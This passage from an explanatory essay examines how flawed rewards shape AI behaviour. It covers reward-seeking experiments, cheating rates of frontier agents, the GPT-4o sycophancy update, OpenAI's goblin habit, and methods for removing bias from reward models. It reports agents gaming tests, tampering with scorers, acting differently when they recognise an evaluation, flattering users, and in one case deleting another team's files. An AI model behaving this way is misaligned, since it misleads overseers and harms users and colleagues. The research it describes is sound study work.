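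*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an independent attempt to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have influenced the model as intended. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous for this reason. But this freedom to revise the method is also a reason to be careful with positive results. For now, the evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from one run of one family of models.

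### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, borrows a formula from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. After each batch of training, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to how common it is multiplied by its average advantage in reward. Let p be the share of outputs that show the behaviour, and g the amount by which it outscores the alternatives. Advantage is measured from the group's average, which rises as the behaviour spreads, so the behaviour's own advantage is (1 − p)g. It follows that

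$$\text{change in log-odds per batch} \;\propto\; p\,(1-p)\,g$$

For the same reward advantage g, a behaviour found in 1% of outputs spreads about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them. The report found that a behaviour's prevalence before reinforcement learning and its reward advantage together gave better predictions than prevalence alone.

This seems to count against reward-seeking, which is probably rare at first. But *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model, suggests that reward-seeking could still spread if training is varied enough. As Højmark and colleagues point out, tracking what the grader prefers is a general strategy that scores well in many more settings than a narrow habit does.

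In a hypothetical example, a habit that earns reward on one kind of task starts out 1,000 times more common than reward-seeking, and each round of training doubles the weight of whatever earns reward. After 20 rounds on that kind of task, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 1,000 times more common. If the 20 rounds are split evenly between two kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit doubles only ten times. Reward-seeking works on both, so it doubles 20 times and catches up. With ten kinds of task, each habit doubles only twice, and reward-seeking ends up about 260 times more common than any one habit.

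The example ignores the fact that, under the formula, rare behaviour grows slowly at first. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it was at the start. The lower its starting probability, the more variety was required, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) describes a way to study such effects in real training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare and test arguments that have mostly been made in words.

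The argument from variety is incomplete, because trying to do what people want also works across many tasks. Variety would favour that aim as much as reward-seeking, unless graders make mistakes that reward-seeking can exploit and honest effort can't. Other motives could score equally well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible apply to a family of aims connected with doing well in training. So variety may weaken narrow habits without determining which general aim replaces them. That depends largely on how often the grader is wrong.

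By the same reasoning, a model trained with raters from one group can do well by copying their values. If raters come from many groups with conflicting values, and the prompt reveals who is judging, no single set of values earns full reward, and the model would score better by working out what each rater wants. A broader pool of raters is a natural remedy for one group's bias, but under these conditions it might also encourage a model to tell every group what it wants to hear. None of these papers tested this possibility.

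### What rates of cheating leave open

Current models differ enormously in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. InternetUA's report adds the figures for the Claude and Grok models and for Gemini 3.8 Flash:

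| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that counts as cheating any tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using. The deletion might reflect reward-seeking, but it might equally reflect carelessness or a habit of finishing tasks regardless of the consequences.

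A low cheating rate is just as ambiguous. The model may care about doing the job properly, expect the grader to catch and punish cheating, or recognise the scenario as a test of whether it cheats. The late o3 checkpoint shows that a single rate can mislead, because someone who tested only the version that believed its grader rewarded honesty might have called the model fairly trustworthy.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the institute's hacking tasks, which have strict rules and tempting shortcuts. Højmark and colleagues note that in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate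 the evaluator METR had recorded for any public model in one of its set-ups. Yet OpenAI's newer models now have the lowest rates on Gray Swan's test. They may have better aims, or training may have taught them which shortcuts graders look for. Differences between the tests could also account for some of the change.

Current models may not have a single motive for trying to score well by unintended means. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes these attempts as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly suggestive of a family of motives centred on doing well in training and tests.

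### Whether a reward-seeker would keep its raters' prejudices

If a reward-seeking model inherits a bias, whether it shows that bias would depend on what it believes about its grader. For example, if a reward model gave lower scores to answers in African American Language, as the audits found for dialect conversions, a chatbot that copied this preference would avoid the dialect everywhere. A reward-seeking chatbot, by contrast, would avoid it only while it expected a grader with that preference, and would stop if it believed that the grader now valued the dialect.

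The experiments tested coding style and honesty, not social prejudice, and the grader in the documents was an automated program. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research and one of Højmark's co-authors, says that models search for a literal grading program in agentic coding tasks, and that the grader models reason about is not an actual human, nor apparently some other human authority. A program that runs tests does not assess dialects or whether a user was right to quarrel with his sister. Raters' prejudices matter most in ordinary conversation, where Højmark and colleagues think a model may well rely on habits instead of reasoning about graders. Copying, along with what chatbots inherit from their base models, therefore remains the simpler explanation for most of their social bias and flattery.

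Even a true reward-seeker might not drop a prejudice as soon as training ended. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a grader, and they cite evidence that models sometimes misjudge whether a grader is present. A model that always assumed a grader was present would behave as though training had never stopped. A reward-seeker could also be wrong about what graders like. The model in Marks and colleagues' experiment served preferences that its developers had invented, so a model could in principle act on a prejudice it had read about, even if none of its raters held it.

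The main difficulty for auditors is that a reward-seeking model may treat an audit as another graded task. If it expects the auditor to penalise prejudice, it will answer fairly while it recognises the audit, and matched pairs of prompts will not reveal the prejudice. The method used on o3 suggests a way round this. Researchers could train one copy of a chatbot on documents saying that its graders look down on a dialect, and another on documents saying that they respect it, then compare the advice each copy gives to people who write in that dialect. If the advice differed, the prejudice would depend at least partly on beliefs about the grader. If both copies had absorbed the documents but gave equally prejudiced advice, the more likely source would be a habit that no longer depends on the grader.

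## Cases from systems in use

Causes are harder to establish in systems in use than in the laboratory, but in four cases there is enough evidence to trace at least part of the path from a flawed target to its effects. Two of these, a health-care algorithm and Twitter's feed, went wrong by predicting a poor substitute for what people needed or wanted. Reinforcement learning is not needed to explain either problem. The other two are OpenAI chatbots trained with a reward.

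### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the most widely used algorithms for identifying patients who need extra care. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its care management programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

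The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Its inputs left out race. The error lay in its prediction target, not in a reinforcement-learning reward, and it didn't learn by trial and error or have a loophole to exploit. But cost played the same part as a proxy reward, because it stood in for how much care each patient needed, which was what the hospital wanted to know.

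At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate the effect of an unbiased score, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

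As a forecast of cost, however, the algorithm showed little racial bias. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The problem was that hospitals and insurers had spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although everyone in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and prejudice among doctors. Cost records don't separate these causes, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from prejudice and how much from poverty. In either case, a more accurate forecast of cost would have reproduced the gap more closely.

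The researchers then trained three new predictors on the same data by the same method, changing only the target:

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

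This is the best causal evidence in any of the four cases, because only the target varied. The mistake was also easy to make. All three predictors identified costly and sick patients reasonably well, so a developer who compared them only on accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the first. Cost was also an understandable choice, since saving money was one of the programme's aims.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. People often propose human review as a safeguard against biased algorithms, but here it raised the share of Black patients by much less than a better prediction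 target would have.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial on existing records. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported at the time that the researchers were still working with the manufacturer, so the 84% doesn't measure what later happened to patients.

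The new target may have a milder version of the same fault. Someone who rarely sees a doctor gets fewer diagnoses as well as smaller bills, so counting diagnosed conditions probably understates need in any group with poor access to care. Laboratory results are less affected, though patients still have to reach a laboratory. Choosing among flawed targets doesn't take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that could identify the least biased of the three targets above using records from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

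### What Twitter users clicked and what they said they wanted

Social media ranking takes its target from users' own behaviour, whereas a hospital's spending reflects the conduct of institutions. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a post, reply to it, or linger on it for at least two minutes. The aim was to show people posts they would value, with engagement as the proxy. Ranking resembles best-of-N selection because the algorithm chooses from many posts and users mostly see those at the top. Even a small bias in the scores can therefore change the feed substantially.

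People may reply to an angry post because they want to read such posts, or because they find them hard to scroll past. Engagement alone can't separate these explanations, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) therefore collected a second kind of evidence by asking people.

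In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two lists together and asked the person about each tweet, including what emotions its author expressed, how it made the person feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The newest tweets served as a baseline, which was needed because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

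The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers with a lower opinion of their political opponents. So the algorithm, which was designed to predict people's behaviour, chose political tweets that they wanted less than the ones they would have seen in date order. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. For tweets in general, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, which suggests that a platform can learn something about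 what people want from engagement.

Milli and colleagues simulated the obvious remedy, which is to rank by what users say they want. They couldn't change Twitter's ranking, so they took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

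Some of the users' partisanship remained when they were asked what they wanted to see, which suggests that bias isn't always a reflex that people would disown on reflection. Earlier work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook had found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people's own group. Perhaps people are willing to say that they want fewer posts from political opponents, but not from people of another race. In a further simulation, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, which greatly reduced hostile posts without narrowing people's feeds to their own side. This tie-break adds a value that the users' ratings hadn't supplied, so somebody has to decide to add it.

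The audit has clear limits. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and it measured reactions to single tweets on a single occasion. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues that found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on users' polarisation over periods of up to three months. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Twitter staff and academics moved about two million users to a chronological feed. The study found that the ranking algorithm boosted right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but it found no evidence that the algorithm favoured extreme groups.

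Other people can check this case. Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and released their data and code, and *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* has already reused the data to study which accounts the algorithm favoured.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day, which took about a day.

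OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the likely cause. The company trains its chatbots on several weighted reward signals at once, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under answers, and changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

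An invented example shows how this could happen without any change in what users like. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward, but 2 points higher on users' clicks. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and clicks 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher. Training would then promote flattery instead of discouraging it, and the amplification theory implies that more training would promote it further.

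The bias in this case is people's preference for answers that agree with them. It may be stronger than usual in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where users judge answers to their own prompts, if Shapira and colleagues are right about such users.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations showed no cause for alarm, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. These trials could hardly have exposed the problem, because they measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a flattering model will do well on both if users like flattery.

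The trials may even have made things worse. For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company tested several candidate versions on users, who preferred the answers of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it. Picking the version users like best is itself a form of optimisation, and it pushes in the same direction as training on clicks.

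Some people at OpenAI had noticed that something was wrong, though accounts differ on how clearly they said so. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly" off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside formal testing. OpenAI accepts that it overruled its testers because the user trials were positive, and it calls this the wrong decision. It could have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

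The evidence that the thumbs reward caused the flattery is limited. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own teams blamed giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, and OpenAI first blamed a focus on short-term feedback. But in its longer account, OpenAI describes several changes that "may have played a part" and calls this an early assessment. To isolate the reward's effect, OpenAI would need to train the same model again without it and compare the two, and it has published no such comparison. Outsiders cannot run one because they lack the clicks, the other reward signals and the weights given to those signals.

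There are also signs of other causes. The version that OpenAI restored, released in late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, so at least some of the sycophancy came before the April release. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that several kinds of sycophancy were already common in the base models of the families it tested, and that the largest increase generally came when developers trained models to imitate example answers, before any training with rewards. OpenAI's updates also include training of this kind. Most plausibly, the new reward made an existing tendency suddenly worse, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

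Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases show how much can be at stake when a chatbot validates whatever a person tells it. They are poor evidence about this reward because they cover a much longer period than the few days before OpenAI withdrew the update, and because they include no comparison with similar people who didn't use ChatGPT.

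After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo linked to his announcement set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to build a chatbot that people like coming back to, even after fixing a reward signal.

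### How a reward for nerdiness produced goblins

The fourth case is less serious, but OpenAI traced its cause more closely. ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy. OpenAI instructed it to be a playful and wise mentor who undercut pretension. OpenAI also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage this style, and they developed a habit of comparing things to goblins.

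OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company noticed its models' growing use of the word "goblin". In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, which didn't seem alarming at the time. The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that use in the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881% compared with GPT-5.2, to about 40 times as many mentions.

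The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent as in the rest of ChatGPT. This pointed to the Nerdy training, but the playful instructions alone might have explained it. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher. That percentage does not measure how much higher the scores were.

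OpenAI says that it unknowingly gave high rewards to creature metaphors. Presumably, these metaphors often appeared in answers that were playful in the intended way, so rewarding that style also rewarded the metaphors. No prejudice was involved in this case. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or an AI judge supplied the scores, so there may not have been a human bias of any kind.

In this case, a side effect of a reward spread beyond the conditions where the developer applied it. OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions rose during training with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. As an invented example, if training raised the rate from 1 in 100 answers to 10 in 100 with the instructions, it would also raise the rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000 without them. The habit would still look like a quirk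 of one personality because it would be much more common with the instructions, even though every user had become about ten times as likely to see it.

The habit also spread through the training data. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for later training. If a reward makes a model mention goblins more often, more of the reused answers contain goblins, and the next model learns to use the word by imitation, even without the reward. OpenAI searched the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

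OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. For its coding tool, Codex, the company resorted to giving the model a written instruction not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports.

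OpenAI's explanation is more convincing here than in the GPT-4o case because its researchers compared scores on outputs for the same task and followed the habit through training under two conditions. This still wasn't a controlled experiment, since training included many other rewards and data, and OpenAI hasn't reported a run that left out only the Nerdy reward. Researchers can't use GPT-5.5 to separate the two routes either, because the reused answers and the reward may both have affected it. Outsiders also have to trust the company's figures, as they do for GPT-4o.

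Researchers can, however, build imitations of the problem. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, answer 10,000 ordinary requests under a prompt partly copied from OpenAI's Nerdy instructions, with an added order to mention goblins. The answers that mentioned goblins were kept as training examples, to study how such habits carry over to other contexts. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) plants a similar habit in preference data, with phrases such as "config goblin". These set-ups let anyone study how a verbal habit spreads, but they can't confirm that OpenAI's reward introduced the goblins by accident, because their designers put the goblins in on purpose.

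A social bias could spread in the same ways, though this has not been shown. If a reward for one style of career advice slightly favoured steering women away from engineering, training could carry the habit into other styles, and reusing the model's answers as training data could pass it to the next model. The bias would be much harder to notice than the goblins, which OpenAI's staff could find by searching for a word, because no single word would identify biased career advice.

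## Trials of ways to remove bias from rewards

OpenAI dealt with the goblins by dropping the reward that favoured them and filtering its training data. Developers can rarely drop a reward to remove a social prejudice or a bias towards flattery, because the same reward teaches the chatbot to be useful. Researchers have instead tried correcting the reward model, replacing the raters, asking a wider range of people, and building systems that treat a written reward only as evidence of what its designer wanted.

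### Cutting a bias out of a reward model

A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers and calculates a score from that list. If a bias corresponds to a single direction in the space of such lists, a developer may be able to delete that direction and keep everything else. *One Bias After Another* tests this on five public reward models, four among the strongest available and one older model.

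To correct a bias against hedging, the researchers wrote pairs of answers that differed only in that respect. One answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the other simply stated the answer. They recorded the reward model's list of numbers for each, averaged the lists for the hedged answers, and subtracted the average for the plain ones. This gives a direction p, which they scaled to length 1. For any new answer with the list h, the corrected list is

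$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

where p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p, and α sets the strength of the correction. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), full strength (α = 1) gives (0, 4). The reward model then scores the corrected list as usual, without any retraining.

Before the correction, all five models preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. Afterwards, they penalised hedging less. They still preferred plain answers on questions they got right but preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong, as a good judge would.

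The method also reduced length bias. The older model favoured wordy answers to maths problems. Several newer ones penalised wordiness so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one, apparently because their developers had selected training data to prevent a bias towards long answers. The position of an answer in a list also affected its score, and the method reduced this effect in three of the five models.

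The corrections lowered overall accuracy on a standard test only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst. But the right strength varied between models. A full-strength correction for a preference for answers labelled "high confidence" raised the correlation between the confidence a model preferred and the answer's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

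Agreement with users was much harder to remove. The researchers chose questions that each reward model answered correctly by itself, then added a user's suggestion:

| Reward model | Sided with a user who was wrong | Sided with a user who was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
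| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The ideal figures would be 0% and 100%. DeBERTa's errors may not all be due to deference, because it chose the correct answer only 60% of the time even when the user supported that answer, so it probably got some questions right by luck. AllenAI's model is a clearer case of deference.

Deleting the direction for agreement couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. The researchers conclude that the reward models' signal for agreement overlaps with useful signals. This fits the audits of preference data, in which much of raters' preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. A reward model trained on such choices may have no separate direction for agreeing with users who are wrong. The researchers also expect a simple correction to work poorly on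 a bias they found towards the writing styles of particular language models.

### Penalising length

Removing a bias from a reward model doesn't guarantee that a chatbot trained on the corrected reward will be better. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for long answers. They used three sizes of penalty, including zero, and four training runs for each:

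| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But at the highest setting, the model was wrong more often on open questions and slightly more confident. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Reinforcement learning alone can't explain these changes, because they didn't appear in the runs without a penalty.

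Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that reward models favour confident answers and that hedging adds words, so when longer answers are penalised, the chatbot can get a higher reward by dropping the hedges and sounding sure. They didn't test this explanation directly, and it accounts better for the rise in confidence than for the much larger fall in accuracy. The experiment used only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of prompts. The four runs with the largest penalty give a wide range for trivia accuracy, from 29% to 52%. Still, the result is a clear warning that correcting one fault can create another, and the multiple-choice test would have missed the new one.

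### Why a fixed set of answers can't show where a bias went

Developers usually check a corrected reward model by having it score a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a check can't show whether the correction removed a bias or just moved it, even if the checker knows the true quality of every answer.

In the example behind their proof, a reward model adds up three features of an answer, and only one of them matters. Call them length, confidence and accuracy, with accuracy the one that matters. Each feature follows a normal distribution in the base model's answers. Removing length from the reward then changes the average of either other feature after training by

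$$\text{change} = -\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(\text{length},\ \text{feature})}{\beta}$$

where β is the price of moving away from the base model. A reward for length also promotes whatever tends to accompany length in the base model's answers. When the reward for length goes, so does that side effect. The table shows four base models, with invented numbers and β set to 1:

| In the base model, longer answers tend to be | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | What the correction did |
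|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0 | +0.5 | Removed the bias |
| Less accurate and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improved accuracy but increased confidence |
| Slightly more accurate and less confident | +0.5 | −0.1 | Moved the bias to confidence |
| More accurate | 0 | −0.5 | Removed something useful |

Now suppose a developer tests the correction on a fixed set of answers from another source. The results are the same in all four cases, because the answers and scores are the same. Only the base model differs, and the test doesn't use it. Adding more answers or features to the test doesn't help.

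There is an exception if the answers come from the base model the developer is about to train. The developer can then reweight the answers by their rewards, as in the formula for RLHF, to estimate what training will do. But this estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the base model rarely gives.

Tests that only rank answers also fail to detect changes in the scale of the scores, which a correction can easily cause. Halving every score, for example, leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty for moving away from the base model.

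Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can tell the four cases apart by optimising once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, then comparing the outputs' true quality and every other feature that might have become a new bias. They recommend using a short training run or best-of-N selection with at least two base models, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The comparison can rule out new biases only in the features that the developer measures. It also requires a good measure of true quality, which is hard to find for open-ended advice.

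They applied part of this test to two published corrections for length, using five reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. The first, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores rise with length across a whole collection of answers and subtracts the trend. It cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But picking the best of 64 means comparing answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation strengthened slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On open-ended prompts, the selected answers got worse with two of the reward models and better with two. With one model, accuracy on maths problems fell by 3.6 points.

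The second correction was the method that several of the same researchers had developed in *One Bias After Another*. On open-ended prompts, it improved the selected answers with four reward models but made them worse with AllenAI's.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. In five, output quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the retest just described. Another twelve reported better outputs but didn't measure enough other features. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the effect on output quality. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the resulting chatbot.

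The standard is demanding, so this doesn't show that most remedies fail, and the twelve that reported better outputs may well have worked. But the concern applies to any correction that targets one feature, including the minimal penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived. In data from Cheng and colleagues, replies that endorsed a user at fault were about 125 characters shorter than other replies, so a penalty on length might even encourage flattery. The training experiment showed no significant change in how often the model gave up correct answers under pressure.

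### Replacing raters with written principles

Developers can also change who judges a model's answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels for harm. The chatbot first criticised and revised its own answers according to a list of written principles, and was then trained on the revisions. Next, it produced pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons in training.

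Crowdworkers preferred the chatbot trained with an AI judge to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. Many remedies lack such a test of the trained system, but this test can't reveal a bias that the crowdworkers share. If they like answers that sound confident, they will also like a chatbot that learned to sound confident from an AI judge.

Anthropic used written principles to make the chatbot's aims easier to inspect and to avoid collecting new labels whenever those aims changed. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) contrasts the explicit values in a document with the values implicit in many human ratings.

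But someone still has to write the principles, and an AI judge has to interpret them. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested a single principle that amounted to doing what is best for humanity, and concluded that general and specific principles both have value. A specific principle gives its writer more control, while a general one leaves more to the judge's idea of what is best, which it learned from text and preferences that people supplied. Even a specific principle can have effects its writer didn't intend, as when the supportiveness rubric in Meta's experiment increased agreement with people who were wrong.

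*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that evaluators had no significant preference between systems trained on human feedback and systems trained on AI feedback for summaries and helpful conversation. It repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. This description understates human bias, since studies find that raters share leanings towards agreement and assertiveness. Bias in AI feedback is a real problem, because one AI judge can make the same mistake in every comparison. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models the judge's reward as the true reward plus a consistent bias, such as a preference for wordiness, and warns that successive rounds of training can reinforce that bias.

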